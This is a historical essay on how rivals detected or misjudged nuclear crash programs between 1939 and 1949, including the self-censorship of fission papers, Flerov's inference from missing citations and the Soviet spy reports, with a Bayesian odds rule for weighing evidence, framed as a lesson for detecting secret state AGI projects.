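# Detecting a rival's decision to launch a crash technology program: the nuclear cases and what they imply for AGI

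## What there was to detect, and how to weigh a sign

A crash program is a state effort that gives one technology priority for money, people and materials to finish it as fast as possible. Governments usually hide the decision to start one for a weapon, so rivals have to infer it from outside evidence such as scientific journals, spies' reports, purchases of unusual materials and the movements of well-known scientists. The best-documented cases are nuclear and date from 1939 to 1949. Soviet physicists and spies detected a real Anglo-American program. The Allies feared a German crash program that did not exist. After the war, the United States badly misjudged how soon the Soviet Union would have a bomb. A government that suspected a rival of running a secret state project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people,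 would face the same problem.

### Why a bomb needed factories

Late in 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, split the uranium nucleus by bombarding it with neutrons, a process called fission. Each fission releases millions of times the energy of a chemical reaction, along with two or three neutrons that can split further nuclei (Reed 2020, *Piles of piles*). If enough of them do, a chain reaction follows, which engineers can hold steady in a reactor or let grow uncontrolled in a bomb. None of this was secret. Hahn and Strassmann published their results on 6 January 1939, and according to *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project* (Kant 2002), physicists all over the world quickly saw that a bomb might follow.

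The obstacle was the material, because only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the variety that splits readily. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which tends to absorb neutrons without splitting. One way around this is to separate out the uranium-235. The two varieties behave identically in chemical reactions and differ in mass by little more than 1 percent, so each step in a separation plant sorts them only very slightly and has to be repeated many times.

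The other way is to make plutonium, an element that also splits readily. In a reactor, some of the uranium-238 captures neutrons and turns into plutonium. Chemists can then extract it, but they must work by remote control behind thick concrete because the used fuel is so radioactive. The reactor needs tons of uranium and a substance to slow the neutrons, either very pure graphite or heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. Uranium-235 and plutonium, the fissile materials, are the explosive in an atomic bomb and the hardest part of it to make.

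Laboratories alone could not make enough plutonium for a bomb in a practical time, as calculations in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) show. A reactor running on natural uranium makes about three-quarters of a gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of power. The three American production reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, ran at 250 megawatts each, so together they made about 560 grams a day. The Nagasaki bomb held about 6.3 kilograms, or eleven days' output. At the same rate per megawatt, CP-3, an American research reactor of 0.3 megawatts, would have needed more than 75 years to make that much.

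Most of the Manhattan Project's money went to producing fissile material. Popp and colleagues put the cost of the uranium separation plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, at about $1.2 billion and the cost of Hanford, which made plutonium, at $390 million. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, cost $74 million. At its peak in mid-1944 the project employed about 125,000 people, and by the end of the war Oak Ridge was using close to 1 percent of all the electricity generated in the United States. An effort that large leaves traces that a few dozen physicists do not. Yet as far as Popp and colleagues can tell, German intelligence had no inkling of it.

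### Research, decision and pace

An outsider may want to know whether a rival is doing research at all, whether its leaders have decided on an all-out effort, or how fast that effort is going. Evidence that answers one of these questions can be nearly useless for the others.

Research was the easiest sign to find and the least informative, because almost every power with good physicists had some. Reed counts about ninety experimental and working reactors in six countries between 1939 and the end of 1946, about twenty of them in Germany. The historian Mark Walker, writing for the Deutsches Museum in Munich, judges that the German and American projects had reached similar results as late as the summer of 1942. By then they differed in how much material they used. The reactor experiment that gave German physicists in Leipzig their first clear success used about 570 kilograms of uranium and 140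 kilograms of heavy water, while Enrico Fermi's comparable experiment in Chicago contained about 32,000 kilograms of graphite.

Even official interest in a bomb is far from a decision to build one. In *A Lecture on Bomb Physics*, Werner Heisenberg told senior German research officials on 26 February 1942 that pure uranium-235 would be an explosive "of unimaginable force", and that a working reactor would produce another such explosive that was easier to obtain. A spy in the hall could have reported this accurately, but anyone in London who concluded from the report that Germany had a crash program would have been wrong.

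Pace is even harder to judge, because it lies partly in the future. Houghton (2013), in *The Principal Uncertainty*, a history of American atomic intelligence, notes that analysts can count tanks or measure an aircraft's speed, but have to estimate what a rival's scientists might achieve later, and tend to extrapolate from a general opinion of how good those scientists are. American analysts knew that the Soviet Union wanted a bomb, but they gave 1953 as the earliest probable date for one. The first Soviet test took place on 29 August 1949.

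### What each state decided, and when

The decisions that outsiders were trying to detect, or should have been, fall within four years.

| State | Date | What its leaders decided |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | By September 1941 | To acquire a bomb in the shortest possible time; no production plant followed during the war |
| United States | 9 October 1941 | To find out whether a bomb was possible and at what cost, without going on to production |
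| United States | June 1942 | To build the plants: the crash program begins |
| Germany | February to June 1942 | To continue on a laboratory scale with a reactor as the goal; no industrial bomb effort |
| Soviet Union | 28 September 1942 | To start a small research project and report on feasibility |
| Soviet Union | 20 August 1945 | To build a uranium industry and produce a bomb: the crash program begins |

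Britain was the first to decide to build a bomb, according to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*. In July 1941 a committee of British scientists judged a uranium bomb feasible in the MAUD report, and by September Winston Churchill, his scientific advisers and the chiefs of staff had all accepted its recommendations. A year later the country had neither the steel nor the skilled men for even a pilot separation plant, and the minister in charge warned Churchill that wartime Britain could not build the factories. A rival who learned of the British decision would have been right that Britain intended to build bombs, but badly wrong about what bombs would result unless he also knew that the work was moving to America.

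The American decision is hard to pin to a day, but the best single date for the start of the crash program is 17 June 1942. On 9 October 1941 Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran war research, had briefed President Franklin Roosevelt on the British findings. Roosevelt told him to move quickly but not to go beyond research and development without further authority, according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*. In March 1942 Roosevelt wrote to Bush that "the whole thing should be pushed". Money for factories came in June, when Bush sent him an $85 million plan for several separation plants, a heavy-water plant and a reactor, and Roosevelt wrote "OK" and his initials on the covering letter of 17 June. Builders broke ground for the first big plant at Oak Ridge only in February 1943, so the largest traces of the decision did not appear until about eight months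 after it was made.

Historians with access to the files still disagree about when one of the steps took place. A handwritten note from Roosevelt to Bush, also beginning "OK", gives a day and a month but no year. The Department of Energy dates it to 19 January 1942. Reed, in an article on the note, shows that the month could equally be read as June, but does not settle the question. Documents of the period also often left out plutonium and even the bomb itself for security, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account of 1945. A spy could therefore have copied the right file without finding the decision in it.

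In the winter of 1941–42, German Army Ordnance, the weapons office that had run the uranium work since September 1939, decided that the research was worth continuing in laboratories. It ruled out the massive shift to industrial scale that, according to PBS's *Nazis and the Bomb*, any serious attempt at a bomb required. The project's future was settled after leading physicists met Albert Speer, the armaments minister, in June 1942 and gave him no prospect of a bomb in time for the war. Kant and the historian David Cassidy, in his introduction to Heisenberg's lecture, date the meeting to 4 June; Reed gives 6 June. The whole project never employed many more than seventy to a hundred scientists.

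The Soviet Union had a bomb project for almost three years before it had a crash program. On 28 September 1942 the State Defense Committee, Stalin's war cabinet, ordered the Academy of Sciences to resume uranium research and to report by 1 April 1943 on whether a bomb or a uranium fuel was possible. The order provided for one special laboratory, some small separation equipment, and enough uranium-235 for physics experiments (*Decree No. 2352 cc of Ukrainian State Committee of Defence*, 1942, Wilson Center Digital Archive; "Ukrainian" is a cataloguing error). A 1995 essay in The New York Review of Books on David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* describes the work as slow, short of uranium, and without the status of a crash program.

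Stalin's order of 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, began the crash program. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Soviet State Defense Committee Edict No. GKO-9887ss/op* (1945) set up a Special Committee under Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, with power over uranium mining at home and abroad, the construction of plants and the production of a bomb. The committee had its own line in the state budget, and no outside body could ask about the work without special permission. An observer who discovered the Soviet laboratory in 1943 would have found a real bomb project, but a report of a crash program would have been two years early.

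### The odds rule

Evidence about a hidden decision seldom settles the matter. It shifts the odds, and probability theory supplies a rule for how far. A sign, in this setting, is anything observable from outside that is more likely, or less likely, if the rival has launched the program. The prior is the probability an observer gives to the program before taking the new sign into account. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the sign if the program exists, divided by the probability of seeing it if the program does not exist. The rule, a form of Bayes' theorem, is then:

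*posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio*

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 20 percent chance is odds of 1:4. In an invented example, an observer gives a rival's program a 20 percent chance of existing, then learns of a huge new plant with no obvious civilian use. He thinks he would have an 80 percent chance of learning of such a plant if the program existed and a 10 percent chance if it did not. The likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 10, or 8. Multiplying the odds by 8 raises them from 1:4 to 2:1, a probability of 67 percent. A colleague who started at 2 percent and accepts the same ratio ends at 14 percent. They disagree only because they started with different probabilities, or priors. In the 1940s, priors rested heavily on reputation. Houghton records that American leaders had a deep belief in German scientists. Many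 in the West thought Soviet science backward.

A sign that is equally likely with or without a crash program has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not change the observer's estimate of whether a program exists. Suppose an agent reports in 1942 that German physicists are experimenting with uranium. They would certainly be doing so if Germany had a crash program, and almost certainly if it did not, because fission was the most exciting subject in physics and the army was already paying for the work. The report should therefore barely change the observer's estimate, even though it feels like evidence because it fits what he fears. The same test applies when scientific papers stop appearing, because censors may hold them back even where no bomb project exists.

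The rule also applies when a sign is absent. In the invented case, an observer who looks for the plant and finds nothing should divide 20 percent by 90 percent, which gives about 0.22, and lower his odds from 1:4 to 1:18. But the rule uses the probabilities of *noticing* a sign, which depend on the observer's ability to detect it as well as on the rival's conduct. German intelligence saw no sign of Oak Ridge, but it would probably have seen none whether or not the plants were there, so its failure to see them was no evidence that America had no program.

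Several signs can be combined by multiplying their likelihood ratios, provided that each adds something new. Two agents who have read the same memorandum are one source, and an analyst who counts them twice will become far too confident. A sign is also weaker evidence if a rival can easily fake it, because it is then more likely to appear when there is no program.

Observers can make two kinds of error. In a false alarm, they conclude that a rival has a crash program when it has none, as the Allies did with Germany. In a miss, they fail to see a crash program that exists or badly misjudge its pace, as the Americans did with the Soviet bomb. (The odds rule applies unchanged to questions of pace, with "a bomb by 1949" and "a bomb by 1953" as the competing hypotheses.) Demanding stronger evidence before raising the alarm reduces false alarms but increases misses. In the simplest case, a government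 should take precautions once the odds of a program exceed the harm from a false alarm divided by the harm from a miss. If a miss would be ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is odds of 1 to 10, or about 9 percent. A government that takes precautions at that threshold should still think the odds are ten to one against a program.

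## Missing papers as a sign of a secret project

Scientific journals are the easiest evidence for an outsider to get about a rival's research, because anyone can buy them. If papers on an exciting subject suddenly stop, the scientists may have begun secret work for their government. Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, drew that conclusion about fission research abroad, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet effort. He was right that the work had gone secret. But physicists in the United States had begun withholding their papers on their own initiative, two years before the American crash program started.

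### How American physicists stopped publishing

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had escaped to England from the Nazis, wanted secrecy before there was any discovery to hide. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) traces his campaign from letters, cables and interviews. In 1935, while looking for a way to start a nuclear chain reaction, Szilard proposed to the head of physics at Oxford that scientists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, which was true of the mechanisms he then had in mind, and found the idea of scientific secrecy alien.

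By January 1939 Szilard was in New York, and the discovery of fission had given him a far better candidate for a chain reaction. He took his worry to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who answered "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down the chance of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that one would work and taking precautions. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, whose laboratory he suspected of working on the same problem. He warned that if fission released more than one neutron, bombs might follow, and physicists might have to stop publishing. He said he would cable if his colleagues agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, but did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and in mid-March Joliot and his collaborators Hans Halban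 and Lew Kowarski reported in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. He disliked the idea but accepted the majority's wish and asked the journal to wait. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré and a close friend of Halban, cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would still submit papers to establish who had been first, but journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would meanwhile exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists and Niels Bohr promised support, although Bohr doubted that fission could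 produce a devastating explosion or that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

Joliot refused. The Smyth report put this down to a single letter that had reached the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined the agreement. The cables and recollections that Weart collected show that he had more reasons. Joliot believed in the open exchange of science. He also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as he could tell, only two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group were promoting. If others published first, his team might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. He expected private copies to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. Finally, an American news release had led the French to think that a group in Washington had already announced the same discovery. In fact, that group had seen only the few neutrons that fission fragments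 give off seconds after fission, too few to sustain a chain reaction.

On 22 April *Nature* printed the most important number, the French estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but either would make a chain reaction a real possibility. In Britain the physicist George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, while Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. Weart thinks the paper may also have prompted letters about uranium to the Soviet Academy of Sciences from Igor Kurchatov, a leading Soviet nuclear physicist, and others. Newspapers had the story too. Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* recounts that on 30 April *The New York Times* ran the headline "Vision Earth Rocked by Isotope Blast" over a report of a physics meeting.

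When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Britain and Germany began to withhold work of military interest. Americans kept publishing about fission, and Szilard tried to stop the most dangerous papers one at a time. In February 1940 he asked the *Physical Review* to hold back his own reactor calculations. That spring Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which meant that graphite could be used in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the figure secret, but he agreed after George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, made the same request. In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that the element later named plutonium could be made. Turner had described the easiest route to a bomb without realizing it, and Szilard persuaded him to hold the paper back.

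Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, two physicists at Berkeley, then published the first step of Turner's route without seeing any link to fission. They reported in the *Physical Review* of 15 June 1940 that they had made neptunium, which decays into plutonium. Scientists as far away as Britain protested the publication.

The American government had meanwhile declined to act. It had set up a committee on uranium, but when Szilard raised secrecy at a meeting on 27 April 1940, an admiral suggested only that the scientists might censor themselves. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, arranged for them to do so. The Smyth report dates his proposal to an April meeting of the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences; Weart places the breakthrough around the beginning of June. Breit asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing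 them. His committee circulated the papers by post, released the harmless ones and limited the rest to a small group of researchers. He promised authors that their work would eventually be published with its original date. According to Weart, censorship of American fission research was total within a few weeks.

Some of the papers were published more than five years after they were submitted. In January 1941 Glenn Seaborg, McMillan and two colleagues sent the *Physical Review* evidence of what they suspected was element 94, and in March Seaborg's group sent confirmation. Both letters appeared in April 1946, according to APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024). The journal's editor, John Tate, had listed 18 withheld letters and articles, and he consulted others before releasing them. Richard Tolman, who had just stepped down as head of the Manhattan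 Project's declassification committee, replied that such a paper belonged to its author and that neither author nor editor was legally required to consult anyone, although doing so would be prudent.

The secrecy did protect some valuable results. German physicists measured carbon, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons for a reactor, and then relied on heavy water, of which they never had enough. Weart suggests that publishing the American figure for carbon might conceivably have changed the course of the war. That seems doubtful, since German leaders turned down an industrial effort mainly because they saw no prospect of a bomb in time, but the figure would have removed an obstacle to a German reactor. However, hiding the results left a gap in the journals that any regular reader could see.

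### What Flerov noticed

Flerov had a personal reason to watch the American journals. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak, working under Kurchatov in Leningrad, were using a detector to count fissions in uranium. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* describes how the detector kept registering fissions after they removed the neutron source. They had discovered spontaneous fission, in which a uranium nucleus splits without a neutron from outside. The *Physical Review* published their note on the discovery that same year.

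A result like that would normally draw attempts to repeat, explain or dispute it, but Flerov found none. According to *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013), he specifically noticed that nobody was citing his paper. Kurchatov's biographer Igor Golovin later said that the lack of any American response helped convince the Soviets that America was developing a bomb. The bookseller Ptak quotes Golovin's remark from a book by the physicist Herbert York.

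By then Flerov was in uniform. Soviet nuclear research had virtually stopped after the German invasion of June 1941, and the air force was training him as an engineer for bombers. He got leave to speak in Kazan, where his old institute had moved, and argued for resuming uranium research. Isai Gurevich, a physicist in the audience, remembered the case as serious and well-grounded, but work did not resume. Flerov was therefore already campaigning when he noticed the missing papers, which made him more determined, according to The New York Review of Books. He may have overrated the evidence, as campaigners tend to do when it supports their side, but anyone with access to the same journals could have checked that the papers were missing.

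Flerov wrote several letters. His 1942 letter to Kurchatov contained pages of calculations to show that a chain reaction with fast neutrons was possible, and a sketch of a "gun"-type bomb, in which a charge shoots one piece of fissile material into another. Flerov told a friend that he hoped the letter would help bring back the "prodigal son", meaning Kurchatov. When Kurchatov did not answer, Flerov wrote to Stalin and proposed a meeting on nuclear research. He warned that once the West had a bomb, there would be "no time to decide who was guilty" of abandoning the work at home. He wrote to Sergei Kaftanov, who was responsible for science at the State Defense Committee, that the first state to make a nuclear bomb could dictate its terms to the world.

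The fate of Flerov's original letters to the government is still unclear, according to *Участие в атомном проекте СССР* ("Participation in the Soviet atomic project"; Dyakov and Gurevich, 2013), a history from the Leningrad institute where he had worked. His proposals are nevertheless well known, partly from what he sent to Kurchatov and to the institute's director, Abram Ioffe.

Chance probably played little part in Georgii Flerov's discovery that nuclear papers had disappeared from foreign journals. The biographical entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich* says he used his spare moments in the army to follow the uranium literature, and sent a series of letters in 1941 and 1942. Scientific Russia's *Georgij Flerov* gives the popular version, in which a lieutenant comes across some foreign journals by accident in the middle of the war, finds that the nuclear articles and their authors have vanished,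 and decides to write to Stalin. That version also leaves out the earlier appeals that had failed.

### How much the silence was worth

The odds rule gives a way to judge Flerov's inference, shown here with illustrative numbers. Suppose an observer gives a secret American bomb program a 10 percent chance, or odds of 1:9. He thinks fission papers would be 90 percent likely to disappear if the program existed and 20 percent likely if it did not. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 20, or 4.5. If the papers do disappear, the odds rise to 4.5:9, or 1:2, and he should give the program a 33 percent chance.

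But war takes physicists away from their own research and makes editors cautious. If the observer thinks war alone would silence the field 60 percent of the time, the ratio falls to 1.5 and the odds rise only to 1:6, a probability of 14 percent. The chance that a program would produce silence is the same as before, so the result depends almost entirely on how often the field goes silent without one.

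In wartime, nuclear papers often stopped appearing before a country had decided to build a bomb. British and French papers stopped in September 1939, two years before Britain made that decision. The Soviet Union is an even better example. In 1941 the physicists Yakov Zeldovich and Yuli Khariton sent a journal the second half of a review of fission, which contained a sound estimate of the critical mass, the smallest amount of material that will sustain a chain reaction. Dyakov and Gurevich note that it appeared only in 1983. An American who applied Flerov's reasoning to Soviet journals at the end of 1941 would probably have suspected a program just when most Soviet physicists had left nuclear research for other war work.

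Published papers did not prove the absence of a secret project, either. Hahn recalled in *Enrico Fermi and Uranium Fission* that he and Fritz Strassmann kept publishing their fission research during the war, while German Army Ordnance was paying for a uranium project.

The American gap was better evidence of a secret project than the British one, particularly before December 1941. The United States was still at peace, so war work explained less, and Breit's main aim was to control papers on uranium. An observer could have checked whether war work was the cause by comparing fission with other branches of physics. If American papers had declined at the same rate in every branch, mobilization would have been a good enough explanation, but it would not have explained a gap confined to fission.

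The inference was also stronger because nuclear physics had been unusually open. Joliot and Weisskopf, who were on opposite sides of the 1939 exchange of cables, had both been guests at a Soviet nuclear conference in 1933, according to *Атомная эра* ("The Atomic Era"), a history from the archive of the Russian Academy of Sciences. Personal contacts shrank after 1937, but journals still arrived, and Soviet physicists learned of fission from them in February 1939. *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR* (1941), an early appeal for military work on atomic energy, relied on recent research papers, most of them published abroad. Someone who relies that heavily on published papers is well placed to notice when they stop. Missing papers would be a much weaker sign in a field that had never published freely, which is a difficulty with AI laboratories that already keep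 important methods secret.

American fission papers also disappeared suddenly, within a few weeks in the summer of 1940, when physicists had just confirmed that a chain reaction might be possible and had made the first element beyond uranium. Scientists who lose interest in a subject drift away over years, and they seldom abandon it just after its most important discoveries.

The lack of response to Flerov's own paper was weaker evidence of a secret project than the absence of papers by well-known physicists. Good papers sometimes go unnoticed. Ptak lists Flerov's among several such cases, beginning with Gregor Mendel's work on heredity, which scientists overlooked for more than thirty years. Neglect could explain why nobody cited one note by two little-known Russians, but it could hardly explain why Fermi and most other leading physicists in the field had stopped publishing on fission at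 the same time.

A spy's list of famous authors would still have had gaps. Dyakov and Gurevich point out that a wartime review by Zeldovich and Khariton mentioned almost every notable nuclear physicist who had published on the subject, but not Robert Oppenheimer or Kurchatov, the future scientific leaders of the American and Soviet bomb projects.

Despite these strengths, the missing papers could not reveal a decision by the country's leaders. Breit's system began in June 1940, when the American government had a nearly inactive committee and no plan to build anything. The papers were just as absent in October 1941, when Roosevelt authorized only research, in June 1942, when he approved the factories, and in 1944, when the project was at its largest. An observer who read only journals would have had the same evidence at each date, and so could not have told when research became a crash program,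 how large it was or how fast it was going.

When Flerov wrote to Stalin in April 1942, he correctly concluded from the missing papers that the West was working on a bomb. But neither Britain nor America had begun to build the plants to make one. The same evidence would have seemed to support a false report that American factories were already under construction.

### Why the silence did not warn Germany

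Szilard and Breit wanted above all to keep results from German scientists, who could see the same gap in the journals. Otto Hahn had certainly noticed it by August 1945, when he was at Farm Hall, the English country house where British intelligence secretly recorded ten captured German scientists. Wellerstein cites a remark in the transcripts, made after the news of Hiroshima, in which Hahn said that British and American journals had published nothing on uranium fission since January 1940. Hahn thought that one paper on spontaneous fission had come out in Russia. This was probably Flerov's paper, whose poor reception abroad had alerted him to the gap.

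Hahn's date is about five months too early, since McMillan and Abelson published in June 1940. He may have misremembered, or the later issues may not have reached him. His 1945 remark also doesn't prove that he found the silence suspicious at the time, and his later essay suggests that he did not. In that essay he recalled that Western journals had stopped publishing on fission, but he connected this with the war, which had cut off Germany's scientific contacts with Britain and soon afterwards with America. He and Strassmann had feared a bomb, but consoled themselves that it was probably at least twenty years away.

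With that belief, Hahn had little reason to react. If an observer starts by giving an American bomb effort a 1 percent chance, the generous likelihood ratio of 4.5 raises it to about 4 percent, and the wartime ratio of 1.5 raises it to only 1.5 percent. These figures are also illustrative. Flerov had the same evidence but started from much higher odds, because he had already calculated that a bomb might work.

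At Farm Hall, the German physicists also seem to have believed that their uranium research was well ahead of anyone else's and that the Allies would want to buy it after the war, according to Wellerstein. Hahn was not doing military work on uranium, and the German project was badly coordinated. Even if he had grown suspicious, it is not obvious who would have collected his observation, compared it with reports from agents and taken it to someone with authority.

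German intelligence did eventually ask about American research, but very late and with the wrong questions. In February 1945 FBI director J. Edgar Hoover told the White House about questions that Germany had sent to a radio agent whom the FBI secretly controlled. The Germans wanted to know where America made heavy water, which laboratories used large quantities of uranium, and how workers there protected themselves from neutrons. They asked nothing about separating uranium-235. Wellerstein infers that the Germans were trying to improve their own reactor and did not realize that the Americans already had huge graphite reactors. Fermi's figure for carbon, which Pegram had persuaded him to withhold in 1940, would have shown them that graphite could work.

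The Americans also tried to make the lack of publications look innocent. In June 1944 General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, had to decide what captured German agents should report to Berlin. His security officers wanted to say that America was doing no atomic work. Groves thought a small academic effort would be easier to believe, so the message named people at certain universities, none of whom were involved in the project. His biographer Stan Norris tells the story in a comment below Wellerstein's article. Wellerstein replied that a better-coordinated German service should have asked where Fermi was. Even a false report with plausible names cannot easily explain why the best-known people in a field have published nothing for four years.

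### Whether Flerov's letter moved Stalin

The order of events is consistent with Flerov's letter having influenced the government. He wrote it in April 1942, and Dyakov and Gurevich date the first government decisions on uranium to May. On 5 June a government commission agreed to recall Flerov and other physicists from the army, at first only for the rest of the year. Ioffe pressed for a full release, and Flerov rejoined the institute on 20 August. The decree that restarted uranium research followed on 28 September.

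Nobody has shown, however, that Stalin read the letter, and the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History leaves the question open. Moscow also had a better source, because by October 1941, six months before Flerov wrote, Soviet intelligence had the text of one of the two reports of Britain's MAUD committee. In *Bomb Geographies*, Högselius and Klüppelberg attribute the Kremlin's new interest to secret reports of this kind. A writer in The New York Review of Books doubts that the letter alone would have made a difference.

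Kaftanov is the official Flerov most plausibly influenced, since one of Flerov's letters to the country's leadership did reach him. Kaftanov already knew something about the subject because, according to his memoirs, he had visited Hahn's laboratory in Berlin during the brief period of Soviet-German friendship before the invasion. He and Ioffe later put the proposal for uranium research to the State Defense Committee. The letter may well have strengthened his case, and it probably helped get Flerov out of the army. The spies' reports are a more convincing explanation for Stalin's decision, because they reached Moscow first and contained a British judgment that a bomb was feasible, whereas Flerov's arguments alone had failed to persuade his colleagues.

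The letter could still have helped check the spies' reports. Beria feared that the British had planted the documents to mislead him. Flerov had reached a similar conclusion from journals and his own calculations, so his evidence did not depend on the same agents. It was also hard to fake, because the Americans would have had to keep many of their best physicists from publishing for almost two years. But officials who consulted Soviet scientists in 1942 did not tell them what the spies had found, so the scientists could not compare the two kinds of evidence. Nothing in these accounts suggests that Beria or Stalin compared them either.

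## Spies' reports and why Moscow hesitated

In the autumn of 1941, about six months before Flerov wrote to Stalin, Soviet intelligence in London obtained secret British papers on the uranium bomb. The papers covered how much uranium-235 a bomb would need, how long it might take to make and what the British government planned to do. A gap in the journals could not show any of this. Moscow did nothing about the papers for nearly a year, then set up a small laboratory. Stalin ordered a crash program only after Hiroshima.

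### What the London papers contained

In 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, wrote the memorandum that began the British work. They argued that a bomb would need only kilograms of highly enriched uranium, not tons. The government asked six physicists, the MAUD committee, to check this. The historian David Holloway summarizes the committee's July 1941 report in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018). The committee judged that a bomb was possible with about 25 pounds (11 kilograms) of highly enriched uranium, and proposed a way to enrich it. As Holloway remembers the report, the work would take two to three years.

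Moscow also received a government panel's comments on the report, according to the essay on Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books. *Did the fifth man hand the A-bomb secret to Russia?* (Burrell, 1998) quotes a later memorandum in which Pavel Fitin, the head of Soviet foreign intelligence, wrote that the first material from London covered both the science and the British government's measures to organize the work. The government's measures mattered more for detecting a program, because physicists in several countries could have worked out that a bomb was possible, but only someone with access to government papers could report what ministers intended to do about it.

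### Cairncross or Maclean?

Fitin named John Cairncross as his source, but Cairncross denied it, and the question is still not fully settled. Cairncross and the other candidate, Donald Maclean, belonged to the Cambridge Five, a group of British officials who spied for Moscow. Cairncross was private secretary to Lord Hankey, a minister with special responsibility for atomic research. The historian John Earl Haynes told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that this post would have let him see every report that reached Hankey's office.

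Cairncross was undoubtedly a spy. In 1964 he admitted to an MI5 officer that Russian intelligence had recruited him in 1936, according to The National Archives' *Confessions from the Cambridge Five*. But in a signed statement, published in a 1994 exchange of letters in The New York Review of Books, he denied passing on atomic papers. He wrote that minutes had listed him as joint secretary of the cabinet's scientific committee through a clerical error, and that his work for the committee had been limited to such matters as finding American scientists seats on transatlantic flights. In the same exchange, Jerrold and Leona Schecter, co-writers of a Soviet spymaster's memoirs, pointed out that a footnote by the KGB, the later Soviet intelligence service, named the source as Maclean, code-named "Leaf".

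The code name may explain the disagreement. London cables of September 1941, which American codebreakers later read in part, open with the words "Material from LEAF". In the Wilson Center's *London KGB* (2011), a collection of these cables, the codebreakers leave Leaf unidentified but note that cables carrying Maclean's material opened the same way. The Russian word for leaf, *list*, is also the Russian spelling of the composer Liszt's name. In *Yellow Notebook No.1 Translated* (Vassiliev, 2007), a set of notes that Alexander Vassiliev took from KGB files in the 1990s, "Liszt" means Cairncross. Leaf and Liszt were therefore probably the same man, and the name in the footnote is probably wrong.

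Cairncross's own argument against Maclean also conflicts with the dates, because he wrote that Maclean had access to the committee's papers in 1942, but they had reached Moscow in 1941. The evidence favors Cairncross as the source, although nearly all of it comes from files that Russian intelligence chose to show. The historian Donald Cameron Watt told Burrell that such files indicate "what the KGB wants us to believe happened". Oleg Tsarev, a former KGB officer, helped edit both the records that Cairncross cited in his defense and the ones that named him.

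### Why Beria did not believe the reports

Moscow knew who its source was but still did not trust him. According to Holloway, the material from the Cambridge Five was so good that Beria suspected a trap. Cook writes in *Radioactive Leak* that Beria thought the British might be luring the Soviet Union into expensive research that would lead nowhere. Even after the Soviet project had started, Beria told its scientists that if the material turned out to be a deception, "down you all go into the cellars!"

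Beria also had little reason to expect a bomb. In 1941 leading Soviet scientists had reviewed a proposal by Maslov and a colleague in Kharkov to use uranium as an explosive, and rejected it as impossible under the conditions of the time. The government then decided against a military program, according to the Wilson Center's *Conclusion on Proposal of Maslov and Spinel*. When the London papers arrived in October, the German army was advancing on Moscow. A weapon that might be ready in two or three years would have been a low priority even if Beria had believed everything in them.

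An invented example shows how much a suspicion of forgery can weaken the evidence. Suppose an intelligence chief gives a British bomb program a 10 percent chance, or odds of 1:9. He sees a 40 percent chance that his agent would obtain such papers if the program existed, and a 4 percent chance that the British would plant them if it did not. The likelihood ratio is 10, so the papers raise his estimate to 53 percent. If he suspects that the British control his agent, he may put the chance of a plant at 20 percent. The ratio is then 2, so the papers raise his estimate only to 18 percent.

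A second source can make up for doubts about the first, but only if the same deception could not have produced both reports. In the example, another report with a ratio of 5 would raise the probability from 18 to 53 percent. Beria could not use Maclean to check Cairncross, because he suspected the whole group. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist who worked on the British project, was a much better check because a separate service, Soviet military intelligence, had recruited him in August 1941. Cook writes that material from Cairncross, and later from a source inside the British project, began to reduce Beria's doubts.

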